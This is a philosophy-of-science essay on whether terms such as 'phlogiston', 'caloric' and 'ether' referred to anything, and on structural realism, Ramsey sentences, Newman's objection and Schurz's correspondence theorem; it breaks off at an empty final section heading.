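In March 1775, Priestley put a full-grown mouse in a vessel of gas from red mercury calx. It lived for half an hour, about twice as long as he would have expected in the same amount of common air. He later breathed some of the gas himself. When he called the gas that he and the mouse had breathed "dephlogisticated air," he was referring to oxygen. But he also used the term for what remains after the substance given off in burning has been removed from air, and in that use it referred to nothing, because burning gives off no such substance.

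So according to Kitcher, some of Priestley's sentences were true. "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than common air" is true if he meant the gas in front of him. Kitcher finds "true doctrines trying to escape from flawed language" in the writings of phlogiston chemists. This is the most natural reading of Priestley so far, since it credits him with his discovery but not with the theory.

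Kitcher treats the ether differently. He distinguishes a theory's working posits, which scientists use to solve problems, from its presuppositional posits, which only seem necessary for the rest of the theory to be true. Light waves were a working posit, and some uses of "light wave" referred to electromagnetic waves. The ether was a presuppositional posit. He says physicists rarely used it to explain or predict anything, so its non-existence should not worry realists.

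Sankey objects to Kitcher's earlier proposal to translate Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" in some sentences and "air from which phlogiston has been removed" in others. A French translator can render "bank" as *rive* (the side of a river) or *banque* (where people keep money) because the English word has two unrelated meanings, but Priestley used his phrase with only one. He called the gas dephlogisticated air *because* he thought it was air without phlogiston, and a translation that separates the two uses no longer shows why he chose the name. Sankey concludes that nobody can translate the phrase into Lavoisier's theory. But a phrase that has no translation can still have a referent, so chemists could compare what Priestley and Lavoisier said about the gas.

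Christina McLeish raised a more damaging objection in the mid-2000s, which she called the discrimination problem: what makes one use of the phrase refer and another fail? She considered three answers:

- *Priestley's thoughts.* He believed that the gas in the jar and the air without phlogiston were one and the same. To say that he "really" meant the gas, we have to separate two ideas that only someone with modern beliefs would separate.
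- *Facts outside his mind.* Oxygen was in the jar and entered his lungs. But the qua problem shows that such facts alone don't settle what he was naming.
- *What he would have said.* Perhaps Priestley, on learning that phlogiston doesn't exist, would have said that he had meant the gas. McLeish doubted that there is a fact about this. Even if there is one, it is unclear why it should determine what he referred to in 1775.

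Her objection seems right about most of what Priestley wrote. When he wrote about breathing from a particular vessel, we can reasonably say he meant the gas in it. But when he wrote a sentence such as "plants produce dephlogisticated air", he meant both the gas he had observed and air without phlogiston, and had no reason to give either intention priority. Kitcher's theory needs a dominant intention, which Priestley may not have had in such sentences.

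### Referring to two things at once

McLeish's own solution builds on an idea that Hartry Field proposed in 1973. Field asked what Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativity has two candidates. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, and it grows with the body's speed. Proper mass leaves out the energy of motion and doesn't change with speed. For the Earth orbiting the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, but for a body moving at 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% larger. Nothing Newton said or did determined which one the word referred to, so Field concluded that "mass" partially denotes both.

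Cummiskey quotes his rule for deciding which sentences are true. Each word stands in turn for each of the things it partially denotes. The sentence is true if it is true every time, false if it is false every time, and neither if the results differ. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither, because in relativity it holds for relativistic mass but not for proper mass. "A body's mass is the same at any speed" is also neither, because it holds for proper mass but not for relativistic mass. Newtonian physicists accepted both sentences, but no single quantity makes both true.

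The rule is easy to apply to caloric, if we take the candidates to be internal energy and entropy:

| Sentence | If "caloric" is energy | If "caloric" is entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body contains more caloric when it is hot than when it is cold | true | true | true |
| When hot and cold water mix, one gains the caloric that the other loses | true | false | neither |
| An ideal engine gives out as much caloric as it takes in | false | true | neither |
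| Caloric consists of particles that repel each other | false | false | false |

The first and last verdicts are what we would hope for. The middle two are disappointing, because Black and Carnot each relied on one of them successfully. We could say, as Kitcher might, that Black referred to energy and Carnot to entropy. But Carnot's figures were for energy, so we again face McLeish's question about what separates the uses.

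Field's two candidates for "mass" both exist, whereas in the disputed cases McLeish thought the reasons for saying a term referred are about as good as the reasons for saying it didn't. She proposed that such terms partially referred and partially failed to refer. "Dephlogisticated air" would then partly denote oxygen and partly denote nothing. This describes Priestley's position fairly but gives realists less than they wanted. If we keep Field's rule and count "nothing" as a candidate, even "dephlogisticated air supports combustion" is no longer simply true.

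We also risk making reference too easy again. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* raises the objection that past theories with partially referring terms would be true a priori, meaning true whatever experiments show, unless we separate the descriptions that fix a term's referent from those merely associated with it. If we chose the referent of "caloric" to make the caloric theorists' sentences true, it would be no surprise that many of them were true.

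### Staying within the domain of success

All these verdicts rely on later science. Rivat wants a test that scientists could apply while they still believe the theory. Under this test, a term refers to something only if we can specify that thing within the theory's domain of success, the range where its predictions are accurate. The causal link and the core description still matter, but both have to stay within that range.

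Ernest Rutherford's work on the atom is Rivat's main example. In the early 1910s Rutherford explained why some charged particles bounced back from thin metal foil by proposing that each atom has a small, heavy, charged nucleus. The particles' energy limited how fine a structure they could reveal, so "nucleus" referred to a compact lump of charge at the centre of the atom, not to the neutrons inside it. Rutherford's model also treated the nucleus as a point, but no experiment had tested that, and it did not help determine what the word referred to.

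In modern physics scientists can sometimes estimate a theory's limits from inside it. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate *g*. Rivat adds every correction that might matter at greater heights *z*, with unknown coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and an unknown height *z*₀ at which the law breaks down:

acceleration = *g* × (1 + *a*₁(*z*/*z*₀) + *a*₂(*z*/*z*₀)² + ...)

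Suppose that physicists who have never heard of Newton find that gravity is 3% weaker at 100 km. If they assume that *a*₁ is about 1 in size, then 100 km/*z*₀ is about 0.03 and *z*₀ is about 3,300 km. In Newton's theory, *z*₀ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and *a*₁ is −2. The estimate is wrong by a factor of two, but they can still infer from it that they shouldn't trust the law thousands of kilometres up, and that corrections near the ground are tiny whatever the next theory turns out to be. Rivat argues that terms whose descriptions stay within such limits will probably keep their referents.

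The test gives a sensible result for the ether. Interference and diffraction showed that light behaves like a wave over fairly large distances, and every version of the ether theory included this. No experiment detected the ether's supposed molecules. So nineteenth-century physicists had good reason to think that "light wave" referred to something, but not that "ether" did.

The test is less convincing for phlogiston. Rivat says that chemists had clear evidence of an exchange during burning but not of its details, such as whether phlogiston was lighter than air. "Principle of combustion" could therefore have referred to something, if it meant only an agent that passes into or out of the burning material. But the direction was more than a detail, since little of phlogiston theory remains without it. Rivat also concedes that someone has to choose and interpret the core description before the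 test begins, so the test leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

The table below compares the theories. Where an author did not discuss a word, the entry applies the author's rule to it.

| Theory | Phlogiston | Dephlogisticated air | Caloric | Ether | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (Lewis) | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | oxygen, if a loose fit will do |
| Causal (Kripke, Putnam) | oxygen, or another cause of burning | oxygen | molecular motion | electromagnetic field | oxygen |
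| Hybrid (Psillos) | nothing | depends on the core description | nothing | electromagnetic field | oxygen |
| Metaphor (Cummiskey) | nothing | depends on the metaphor | nothing | nothing | oxygen |
| Use by use (Kitcher) | nothing | oxygen in some uses | energy in some uses | nothing | oxygen |
| Partial denotation (Field, McLeish) | nothing | partly oxygen, partly nothing | partly energy, partly entropy | unclear | oxygen |
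| Domain of success (Rivat) | nothing | depends on the core description | nothing | nothing | oxygen |

Apart from the pure causal theory, the theories of reference agree about "phlogiston" and "oxygen", which philosophers had already settled, but they disagree about the words we wanted help with. An agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston might collect oxygen if it applied the causal theory, but would find nothing to collect if it applied Lewis's theory.

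### Can a theory of reference settle what exists?

The philosopher Stephen Stich came to think that the whole approach was a mistake. He had been a leading eliminativist, one of those who hold that beliefs and desires don't exist. Eliminativists expect a mature science of the mind to reject them much as physicists and chemists rejected caloric and phlogiston. Stich, in *Deconstructing the mind*, reconsidered that view in 1996, and the article with Bishop sets out the argument he had come to distrust:

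1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and "belief" is one of its theoretical terms.
2. The theory is badly wrong.
3. A theoretical term refers only to something that fits most of what its theory says.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

William Lycan was willing to suppose that everyday psychology is badly wrong, but he still thought beliefs exist because he preferred a causal theory of reference. In his view, "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the properties we expect. He and the eliminativists can agree on the facts about the mind and disagree about whether beliefs exist, only because they have different theories of reference.

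Both sides need step 5. Bishop and Stich agree that it is obvious, but this causes trouble because a relation between words and things can't be reference unless it makes step 5 true. The descriptive and causal theories identify reference with different relations, so at most one of those relations can make step 5 true, and perhaps neither does. Nobody had shown that their preferred relation does, and Bishop and Stich had no idea how one would begin to show it. For "phlogiston", the obvious check would be to compare what the relation picks out with the phlogiston that exists, but that requires already knowing whether any exists.

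Bishop and Stich make the same objection to Kitcher. He infers that Priestley's sentence was true because Priestley's phrase referred to oxygen, and that inference needs a principle connecting reference with truth. Everyone would agree that there is such a principle, but Kitcher hasn't shown that the relation he calls reference satisfies it. Kitcher suggested a reply based on the work of John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, who in the 1840s inferred from the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet and then worked out where it would appear. He suggested that philosophers can similarly infer a referent from Priestley's behaviour and then draw conclusions about truth. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers had Newton's physics to support both steps, and that philosophers have no theory of reference nearly as well confirmed.

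Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, blames an ambiguity in "refers". If someone believes that light consists of conscious Gremlins and asks us to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting her eyes, we might say that she is referring to light, since that helps us understand her, but we wouldn't conclude that Gremlins exist. Likewise, Priestley may have been referring to oxygen when he wrote about dephlogisticated air, even though dephlogisticated air doesn't exist. Realists who insist that it does exist would have to accept the central posits of successful old theories generally, which Bishop calls a "metaphysical zoo". They would also have to say that chemists who think they have disproved dephlogisticated air don't understand the phrase.

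Bishop therefore leaves theories of reference out. To find out whether the ether exists, we list everything that current physics uses to explain light and ask whether anything on the list is the ether. This method works quickly for phlogiston, but it isn't entirely neutral. Bishop concludes that light waves don't exist because light consists of photons. Kitcher thinks that "light wave" often referred to electromagnetic waves, which physicists still talk about. The list can't settle their disagreement about what should count as a light wave.

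This suggests a reply to Stich. Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, takes a theory of reference to be a theory of what words are about. If so, it is difficult to keep reference out of the debate altogether, because we can't look for phlogiston or beliefs without some idea of what would count as finding them. Bishop answers, correctly, that people understood words for centuries before anyone had a theory of how they refer, and this is enough for the easy cases.

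Stich's argument holds up well against another possible defense of theories of reference, which is to test them on the easy cases and then trust the best one on the hard cases. Several of the theories in the table give the right results for "phlogiston" and "oxygen" but different results for "ether", so we can't use the easy cases to decide which one to trust.

Bishop summarises Stich's suggestions for how people might settle the hard cases without a theory of reference. They may have agreed in advance on what would have to be true for the thing to exist. Social and political factors inside or outside the science may settle the question, much as committees decided how chemists should classify isotopes. Sometimes nobody cares enough to settle it.

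## Is structure the part that survives?

Philosophers who disagree about whether "ether" referred to anything can still agree that Fresnel's equations for light were right. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall based a form of realism on such agreement. He thought that looking for a referent for "ether" missed the point, because what physicists had kept from the ether theory was its mathematics. He wrote that the continuity "is one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

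Worrall's view, called structural realism, is that a successful theory reveals how unobserved things are related, but not what they are. He said it offered "the best of both worlds", because a structural realist can accept something from both sides of the dispute about realism. Fresnel's success was no miracle if he had the relations right, and the loss of the ether is no reason to think physicists will lose the relations too.

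### The same equations from two theories

In 1823 Fresnel worked out how much of the light striking a glass surface is reflected and how much enters the glass. He treated light as a vibration, at right angles to the ray, in an elastic solid called the ether. Vibrations parallel to the surface and vibrations in the plane of the incoming and reflected rays have separate equations. In the table, *i* is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, *r* is the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass, and the incoming vibration has an amplitude (size) of 1.

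| Direction of vibration | Reflected amplitude | Amplitude inside the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the surface | −sin(*i* − *r*) ÷ sin(*i* + *r*) | 2 sin *r* cos *i* ÷ sin(*i* + *r*) |
| In the plane of the two rays | tan(*i* − *r*) ÷ tan(*i* + *r*) | 2 sin *r* cos *i* ÷ [sin(*i* + *r*) cos(*i* − *r*)] |

The derivation is simplest for light that hits the glass head-on, where the direction of vibration makes no difference. Let *R* be the reflected amplitude, *X* the amplitude inside the glass, and *n* the refractive index, which is how many times slower light travels in glass than in air. Fresnel's reasoning then amounts to this:

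1. The ether doesn't tear at the surface, so its motion just outside the glass matches its motion just inside: 1 + *R* = *X*.
2. No energy disappears. A wave delivers energy in proportion to the density of the ether, the speed of the wave and the square of the amplitude. Fresnel assumed that the ether is equally stiff everywhere, so it must be *n*² times as dense in glass to slow light by a factor of *n*. This gives 1 = *R*² + *nX*².
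3. Rearranging step 2 gives 1 − *R*² = *nX*². Dividing by the equation in step 1 leaves 1 − *R* = *nX*.
4. The equations in steps 1 and 3 together give *R* = (1 − *n*) ÷ (1 + *n*).

For glass with an index of 1.5, *R* = −0.5 ÷ 2.5 = −0.2. The minus sign means that the reflected vibration is reversed. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects 4% of the light.

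In Maxwell's theory, light consists of oscillating electric and magnetic fields. At the surface of the glass, the electric field on one side must match the field on the other, which gives 1 + *R* = *X*. The magnetic field must match too. Relative to the electric field, it is *n* times as strong in glass as in air, and the reflected wave's contribution is negative because that wave travels the other way. This gives 1 − *R* = *nX*. These are the same equations as in steps 1 and 3, so the glass still reflects 4%. Hendrik Lorentz derived the equations for every angle from Maxwell's theory in 1875. Maxwell believed that the fields were states of an ether, but the calculation doesn't need an ether, and later physicists dropped the idea.

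The two theories also agree at other angles. When *i* and *r* add up to 90°, tan(*i* + *r*) is infinite and the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates in the plane of the rays. For an index of 1.5, this happens when *i* is 56.3°. The glass still reflects about 15% of the light that vibrates parallel to the surface, which is the glare that polarised sunglasses block.

*Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (Newman 2005) summarises Worrall's explanation of how Fresnel got so much right. Light does depend on something that changes periodically at right angles to the ray, and Fresnel was right about how the changes are related but wrong about what was changing. Saatsi (2005) gives a slightly different explanation, attributing the success to properties that both an ether and an electromagnetic field can have. This fits the derivation well, because Fresnel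 needed something that matches across the surface and carries energy without loss, and it didn't have to be a solid.

Newman also points out that the case is unusual because Fresnel's equations survived whole, whereas most old equations survive only as approximations to new ones. Some sciences have few equations to keep. Stahl's followers had none for phlogiston, so structural realists need a definition of structure that also covers theories written in words.

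### How to build a Ramsey sentence

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects together with a list of which objects stand in which relations. Three people of different heights, three books at different prices and three suitcases of different weights all have the same structure. If we rank each set from greatest to least, the relation ("taller than", "more expensive than" or "heavier than") holds between each item and every item below it. The structure doesn't specify whether the objects are people or suitcases, or whether the relation is "taller than" or "heavier than".

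Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described in 1929 a way to extract the structure of a theory written in words. Take a toy theory with two lines:

1. Whenever a body burns, phlogiston leaves it.
2. Whenever phlogiston leaves a body, ash remains.

We form the Ramsey sentence by replacing the theoretical term with a variable and putting "there is something" in front: *There is something, x, such that whenever a body burns, x leaves it, and whenever x leaves a body, ash remains.* In general, the Ramsey sentence of a theory T(*t*; *o*), with theoretical terms *t* and observational terms *o*, is ∃*x* T(*x*; *o*), which reads "there is an *x* such that T(*x*; *o*)". It has the same observable consequences as the original theory. For example, both versions of the toy theory imply that ash remains whenever a body burns.

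David Lewis used the same replacement to find out what a theoretical term refers to. In 2002, the philosophers Pierre Cruse and David Papineau used it to argue that a theory's success is evidence that its Ramsey sentence is approximately true, whether or not its terms refer. Realists could then say that something had roughly the properties physicists ascribed to the ether, without deciding whether "ether" named it. Newman thinks this version still fails because its account of reference is incomplete, though it improves on Worrall's, partly because it also works for chemistry and geology.

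"Leaves" could also count as a theoretical term, since nobody ever saw phlogiston leave anything. A strict structural realist replaces it too: *There are a thing x and a relation L such that whenever a body burns, x stands in L to it, and whenever x stands in L to a body, ash remains.* The sentence now describes the unobserved part of the world only by its structure.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman (not the Newman quoted above) found the flaw in this approach in 1928. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who had argued the year before that we know physical objects only through the perceptions they cause. Russell thought different perceptions must have different causes, and that the relations among perceptions mirror relations among the causes. If one patch of green looks darker than a second, and the second looks darker than a third, their causes must stand in some relation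 with the same pattern. Russell concluded that because we can't find out what that relation is, all we know of the physical world is its structure.

Suppose that a scientist announces a discovery of this kind. There are three things in nature, she reports, and a relation that holds from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the first to the third. She seems to have found an order in nature, but Newman's argument shows how little she has found:

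1. If we consider only structure, a relation is a list of ordered pairs, and any list will do.
2. Take any three things, such as a mouse, a teapot and the Moon.
3. Write down the pairs (mouse, teapot), (teapot, Moon) and (mouse, Moon). This list is a relation with the pattern she described.
4. So her report is true if there are at least three things in nature, and it gives us no other information.

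Three objects form nine ordered pairs, if we include each object paired with itself, and any selection from the nine is a relation, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Exactly six have the scientist's pattern, one for each way of ordering three objects. Any three objects have all six. She could make her claim informative by adding that the relation is "heavier than", but then she would be claiming to know more than structure. Russell wrote to Newman that he was ashamed not to have noticed this himself.

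The strict Ramsey sentence of the toy theory has the same weakness. Let *x* be the Moon, and let *L* be the list that pairs the Moon with every body that burns. The first half of the sentence is true by construction, and the second half is true if every body that burns leaves ash. The sentence therefore has no content beyond what we can observe. In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman drew this conclusion about Ramsey sentences in general. If a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains enough objects.

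*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that critics sometimes overstate the result. A Ramsey sentence has the theory's observable consequences, so it is more than a claim about how many things there are. But a realist needs true claims about the unobserved world, and the only one a Ramsey sentence provides is how many things that world contains.

The objection also affects the design of goals. Engineers might hope to protect an agent's goal from changes in theory by stating it structurally, as "collect whatever stands in relation *L* to burning bodies". Unless they limit which relations count as *L*, the agent could satisfy the goal by collecting objects that have nothing to do with burning, such as teapots.

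### Can structural realists answer it?

Worrall and Elie Zahar accepted in 2001 that a Ramsey sentence captures only a theory's empirical content, but argued that this content, properly understood, is enough for a kind of realism. It is hard to see what kind of realism that would be, because if two theories with the same observable consequences are equally true, Fresnel's ether and Maxwell's field were equally good accounts of reflection. Few self-described realists would accept that.

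Cruse, and separately Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, proposed replacing fewer words, because some predicates apply to both observable and unobservable things. A cork can leave a bottle, and an electron can leave an atom. If we keep "leaves" with its ordinary meaning, the Moon no longer makes the toy theory's Ramsey sentence true, because the Moon doesn't leave a burning log. Demopoulos replied in 2011 that, even with such words left in, a Ramsey sentence gives us only the theory's observable content and a claim about numbers. For the toy theory, at least, keeping the word makes a difference, since the sentence can now be false. But this result assumes that we know what it is for an unobservable thing to leave a body, and that is more than knowledge of structure.

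Melia and Saatsi also suggested limiting *L* to natural or causal relations, which would include "heavier than" but exclude a made-up list of pairs. This is the most promising reply, since it directly rules out the contrived relations in Newman's examples. Demopoulos objected that scientists also make important claims about relations that are not natural, and that an ordinary theory means what it does whether or not anyone believes in "natural" relations. The restriction also conflicts with pure structuralism, because calling a relation causal says what sort of relation it is, which a pure structuralist is not supposed to know.

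In *Beyond Structural Realism* (Newman, 2006), Mark Newman argues that every version of structural realism he examines either becomes trivial, collapses into the view that theories only describe what we observe, or collapses into ordinary realism. The replies above fit that pattern. Worrall and Zahar's version is close to the second outcome, and restricting the relations leads towards the third. Even so, a position that goes a little beyond structure may be more cautious than believing in the ether.

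### Hidden natures, or no natures at all?

Worrall's view is usually read as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what we can know. On this reading, things have natures of their own, but science gives us only their relations. As Votsis puts it in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, we know physical objects only as "nodes in a structure". Henri Poincaré similarly wrote of real objects that nature will always hide from us.

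Psillos doubted that anyone can separate structure from nature, because learning how things are related already involves learning something about what they are. Malfatti (2018), in *On the epistemological potential of Worrall's structural realism*, replies that a thing's nature consists of the properties it has apart from any interaction, and its structure consists of the properties it shows when it interacts with other things. This distinction is clear, but under it an electron's charge, as physicists measure it, would count as structure, and it is hard to say what physicists have failed to learn about the electron.

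In 1998, James Ladyman proposed dropping the hidden natures. In his ontic structural realism ("ontic" because it concerns what exists), the world fundamentally consists of structure, and individual objects are secondary or don't exist at all. This structure is modal, meaning it covers what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Ladyman and Don Ross argue that Newman's objection then has no force, because a modal relation is more than a list of pairs. The list that pairs the Moon with every burning log doesn't cover what would happen if we lit another log.

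Ladyman thinks that phlogiston favours the ontic version. He argues roughly as follows:

1. On the epistemic version, we should believe the Ramsey sentence of a successful theory.
2. The Ramsey sentence of phlogiston theory still implies that bodies release something when they burn, and that this thing does everything else phlogiston was supposed to do.
3. There is no such thing, so the Ramsey sentence is false, just as the original theory was.
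4. Yet chemists kept something from the theory. They still class burning, rusting and breathing together, and they still treat smelting as the reverse process.
5. So what they kept was a pattern in how substances behave, which does not depend on any hidden thing having the relations that phlogiston was supposed to have.

The toy theory supports step 3 if "leaves" keeps its ordinary meaning. Heat leaves a burning log, but it also leaves a cooling cup of tea, which produces no ash. Carbon dioxide leaves burning charcoal but not burning magnesium. Replacing the word "phlogiston" with a variable does not correct any of the theory's mistakes.

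An epistemic structural realist could make the weaker claim that something passes one way when a body burns and the opposite way when a smelter turns a calx into metal. That is true of oxygen, but it has the same fault as the watered-down "principle of combustion", because it omits whether the thing enters or leaves the burning body.

The argument is good against relying on Ramsey sentences, but it gives much less support to the idea that structure is all there is. Someone who thinks oxygen atoms are real objects can accept step 5. The phlogiston case supports only the modest part of Ladyman's view, that scientists keep patterns of what would happen under various conditions. He needs other arguments, mostly from quantum physics, for the rest.

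### Choosing the structure afterwards

Kyle Stanford's warning about hindsight applies to structure as well. We know that Fresnel's reflection equations matter because we have read Maxwell. Fresnel also had an equation that made the ether *n*² times denser in glass than in air. In Maxwell's theory, the same *n*² measures how strongly glass responds to the electric field of light. Nobody in 1823 could have said which statements about the ether would have a counterpart like this in a later theory.

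Structural realists can reply that they name the surviving part in advance. They don't go through each theory picking out what turned out to be true, as Psillos did with caloric, but always bet on the equations. Frigg and Votsis set out an argument for this bet:

1. Only successful predictions give us reason to believe a claim.
2. To make predictions, scientists need a theory's mathematical structure, linked to things they can observe, and nothing else about the unobserved world.
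3. Mathematical structure can reveal only the structure of the unobserved world.
4. So structural claims are the only claims about the unobserved world that we have reason to believe.

Psillos rejects the second premise because predictions also depend on assumptions about what the equations describe. He adds that scientists might keep old equations simply because they are useful. Stemeroff (2022) takes up this worry, arguing that the survival of structure may be no more than "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" unless that structure shows how two theories represent the same reality.

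The history of optics gives structural realists a better reply than either side usually offers. In the 1830s James MacCullagh in Dublin and Franz Neumann in Königsberg assumed, contrary to Fresnel, that the ether is equally dense everywhere and less stiff in glass. Step 2 of the derivation then becomes 1 = *R*² + *X*²/*n*, and the answer is *R* = (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) = +0.2. The sign has changed, but the glass still reflects 4% of the light. Physicists in 1840 could therefore see, without Maxwell's theory, that the 4% was safer to believe than either account of the ether's density.

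Stanford would point out a limit to this method. Both camps believed in a mechanical ether, so their agreement would have made the ether look safe too. Comparing rival theories can show that an assumption is unnecessary for a prediction only after someone has thought of a theory without it. Stanford's main argument is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs.

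MacCullagh and Fresnel also disagreed about which way the ether vibrates. According to Maxwell's theory, both had described something real. Fresnel's vibration behaves like the electric field, whose amplitude inside the glass is 0.8, and MacCullagh's behaves like the magnetic field, whose amplitude there is 1.2. Like "caloric", "the vibration of the ether" turned out to have two counterparts, and a physicist could not have chosen between them from the equations alone.

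### Does current chemistry explain it better?

Doppelt uses modern chemistry to explain phlogiston's success. He objects that the structural explanation, which he attributes to Martin Carrier as well as Ladyman, depends on modern chemistry too, because without it we would not know that the structure shared by burning, rusting and breathing is real. He argues that if we rely on the modern theory, we may as well use all of it, since it explains far more. He calls this policy "Best Current Theory Realism".

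He is right that the modern explanation covers more. The shared pattern doesn't explain why charcoal turns a calx into metal and sand doesn't, but a chemist who knows about electrons can explain both. Nobody now learns about the pattern without also learning modern chemistry.

But suppose a chemist had followed Doppelt's advice in 1790. The best current theory was Lavoisier's, so he would have explained phlogiston's success by the movement of oxygen and believed that every reaction in the group involves oxygen. Burning in chlorine would have forced him to revise that explanation, while the pattern of paired, reversible processes survived and came to include more processes. The same is true in optics, where quantum electrodynamics, which replaced Maxwell's account of light in the 1940s, also predicts that glass reflects 4%. Structural realists explain less than Doppelt does, but their claims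 have needed less revision. Schurz has proved a theorem on the separate question of whether successive theories *must* share a pattern.

### Is the structure only in the phenomena?

Bas van Fraassen agrees that science accumulates structure, but he sees no need to look for it behind what we observe. He holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is correct about observable things. Fresnel's equations give the brightness of a reflection at each angle, which anyone can check with a light meter. Physicists kept the equations because any new theory that gave different figures would have been wrong. On this view, the equations' success doesn't need a hidden structure to explain it.

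Ladyman replies that scientists keep more than a record of what they have observed; they also keep explanations, and claims about what would happen in cases that never arise. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because of how the Earth's gravity acts on the Moon's tidal bulge. Physicists have since replaced his theory of gravity with Einstein's, but kept this explanation and its implications for how a moon in another orbit would behave. Similarly, Fresnel's equation implies that a piece of glass with a refractive index of 1.7 would reflect 6.7% of the light that hits it head-on, even if nobody ever makes such a piece.

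This answers anyone who thinks of a theory as a summary of past measurements, but van Fraassen never held that view. He can use Fresnel's equation to predict the reflection from any glass that someone makes. He rejects the further claim that something in nature determines what the reflection would have been from glass that nobody makes, and the equation works equally well without that claim. He regards talk of what would have happened as talk about the theory's models.

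The amplitudes in Fresnel's equations are a harder case for him. A light meter registers brightness, which is the same whether *R* is −0.2 or +0.2, so when Fresnel wrote the equations, and for decades afterwards, physicists had no way to detect the sign. In 1890 Otto Wiener placed a very thin photographic film at a slight angle in front of a mirror, where incoming and reflected light overlap. The film stayed clear next to the mirror and darkened in evenly spaced bands further out. That is what should happen if reflection reverses the vibration that affects the film, as it does in Fresnel's equations.

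A realist will say that Fresnel was right about something beyond the phenomena. Van Fraassen can answer that dark bands on a film are phenomena too, and that his view always covered future observations as well as past ones. Both would still advise a physicist working on the next theory of light to make sure that it predicts the 4% and Wiener's bands.

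## When must an old concept have a counterpart in the new theory?

A new theory of light must reproduce Fresnel's result that glass reflects 4% of the light, but must it also contain something that corresponds to the vibrations he described? Laudan thought such counterparts were the exception and the good examples came mainly from mechanics. Schurz replied in 2009 with a logical theorem that if an old theory and its successor meet four conditions, the successor must contain a counterpart for the expression that produced the old theory's success, however much the two ontologies differ.

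### The four conditions

Let T be the old theory and T* its successor. The letter *x* stands for a material, such as iron, and φ (phi) for a theoretical expression of T, such as "is rich in phlogiston". Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

1. T and T* share a vocabulary for what people can observe or measure without relying on either theory. Using only that vocabulary, we can divide the domain A, in which T made its predictions, into at least two separate kinds of circumstance: A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ ... ∪ Aₙ, where n is 2 or more.
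2. In each kind of circumstance, T connects φ with an observable reaction: Aᵢ(*x*) → (φ(*x*) ↔ Rᵢ(*x*)). In words, a material in circumstances Aᵢ has φ if and only if it shows the reaction Rᵢ. T therefore links one kind of circumstance to another. A material that shows R₁ in A₁ will show R₂ in A₂, and a material that doesn't show R₁ in A₁ won't show R₂ in A₂.
3. T* implies the same links by means of its own theoretical expressions. For each link there is an expression φ*ᵢⱼ such that showing Rᵢ in Aᵢ implies φ*ᵢⱼ(*x*), and φ*ᵢⱼ(*x*) implies that *x* will show Rⱼ in Aⱼ. Other expressions do the same for the links between missing reactions.
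4. Both theories are "causally normal". The shared vocabulary has independent parameters, which describe the circumstances, and dependent ones. A consistent description of *x* in purely theoretical terms implies nothing about the independent ones. For example, what a metal is made of doesn't determine whether anyone will drop it in acid.

If all four hold, T* contains an expression φ* such that T and T* together imply

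A(*x*) → (φ(*x*) ↔ φ*(*x*)).

In any of the circumstances in A, a material has the old property if and only if it has the new one.

Schurz treats the sentences in condition 2 as ordinary rules of measurement, not definitions of φ, so experiments could show them to be false. The sentences can also cover quantities such as mass. Physicists can measure a body's mass on a balance or from its recoil in a collision, so they can predict the recoil from a reading on the balance.

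### The proof for two kinds of circumstance

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with only two kinds of circumstance. Let P be the expression that T* uses to get from R₁ to R₂, and N the one it uses to get from the absence of R₁ to the absence of R₂.

1. According to T*, a material that shows R₁ in A₁ is P, and anything that is P shows R₂ in A₂. A material that doesn't show R₁ in A₁ is N, and nothing that is N shows R₂ in A₂.
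2. Suppose that some material is both P and N. In A₂ it would have to show R₂ and also not show it, so nobody could ever put it in A₂. But causal normality means that a consistent theoretical description can't imply anything about where people put a material. So, according to T*, nothing is both P and N.
3. Suppose that some material is neither. In A₁ it would either show R₁, and so be P, or not show it, and so be N. Therefore nobody could ever put it in A₁, which causal normality again rules out. So everything is one or the other.
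4. N is therefore the same as "not P", and we can rename P as φ*.
5. In A₁, a material now has φ* if and only if it shows R₁. In A₂, it has φ* if and only if it shows R₂.
6. T connects φ with the same reactions in the same circumstances, so φ and φ* always go together in A.

T and T* may contradict each other, and any claim follows from a contradiction, including false claims about which concepts correspond. Schurz therefore shows that the conclusion needs only T* and the measurement rules for φ, and that these are consistent with each other. He leaves out the rest of T, including the claims that T* contradicts.

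He describes the first, third and fourth conditions as rather mild. The third is stronger, because it already requires T* to contain theoretical expressions that provide the links, and the proof only has to combine them into one. He argues that nobody can learn by simple induction from a metal's behaviour in air how it will behave in acid, which is true of the first metal anyone tests. But a chemist who has tested thirty metals in both can make a good guess about the next one without any theory, and a successor that merely listed such regularities would need no counterpart for φ. The theorem therefore applies only to successors that explain the links.

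### Which phlogiston words have counterparts?

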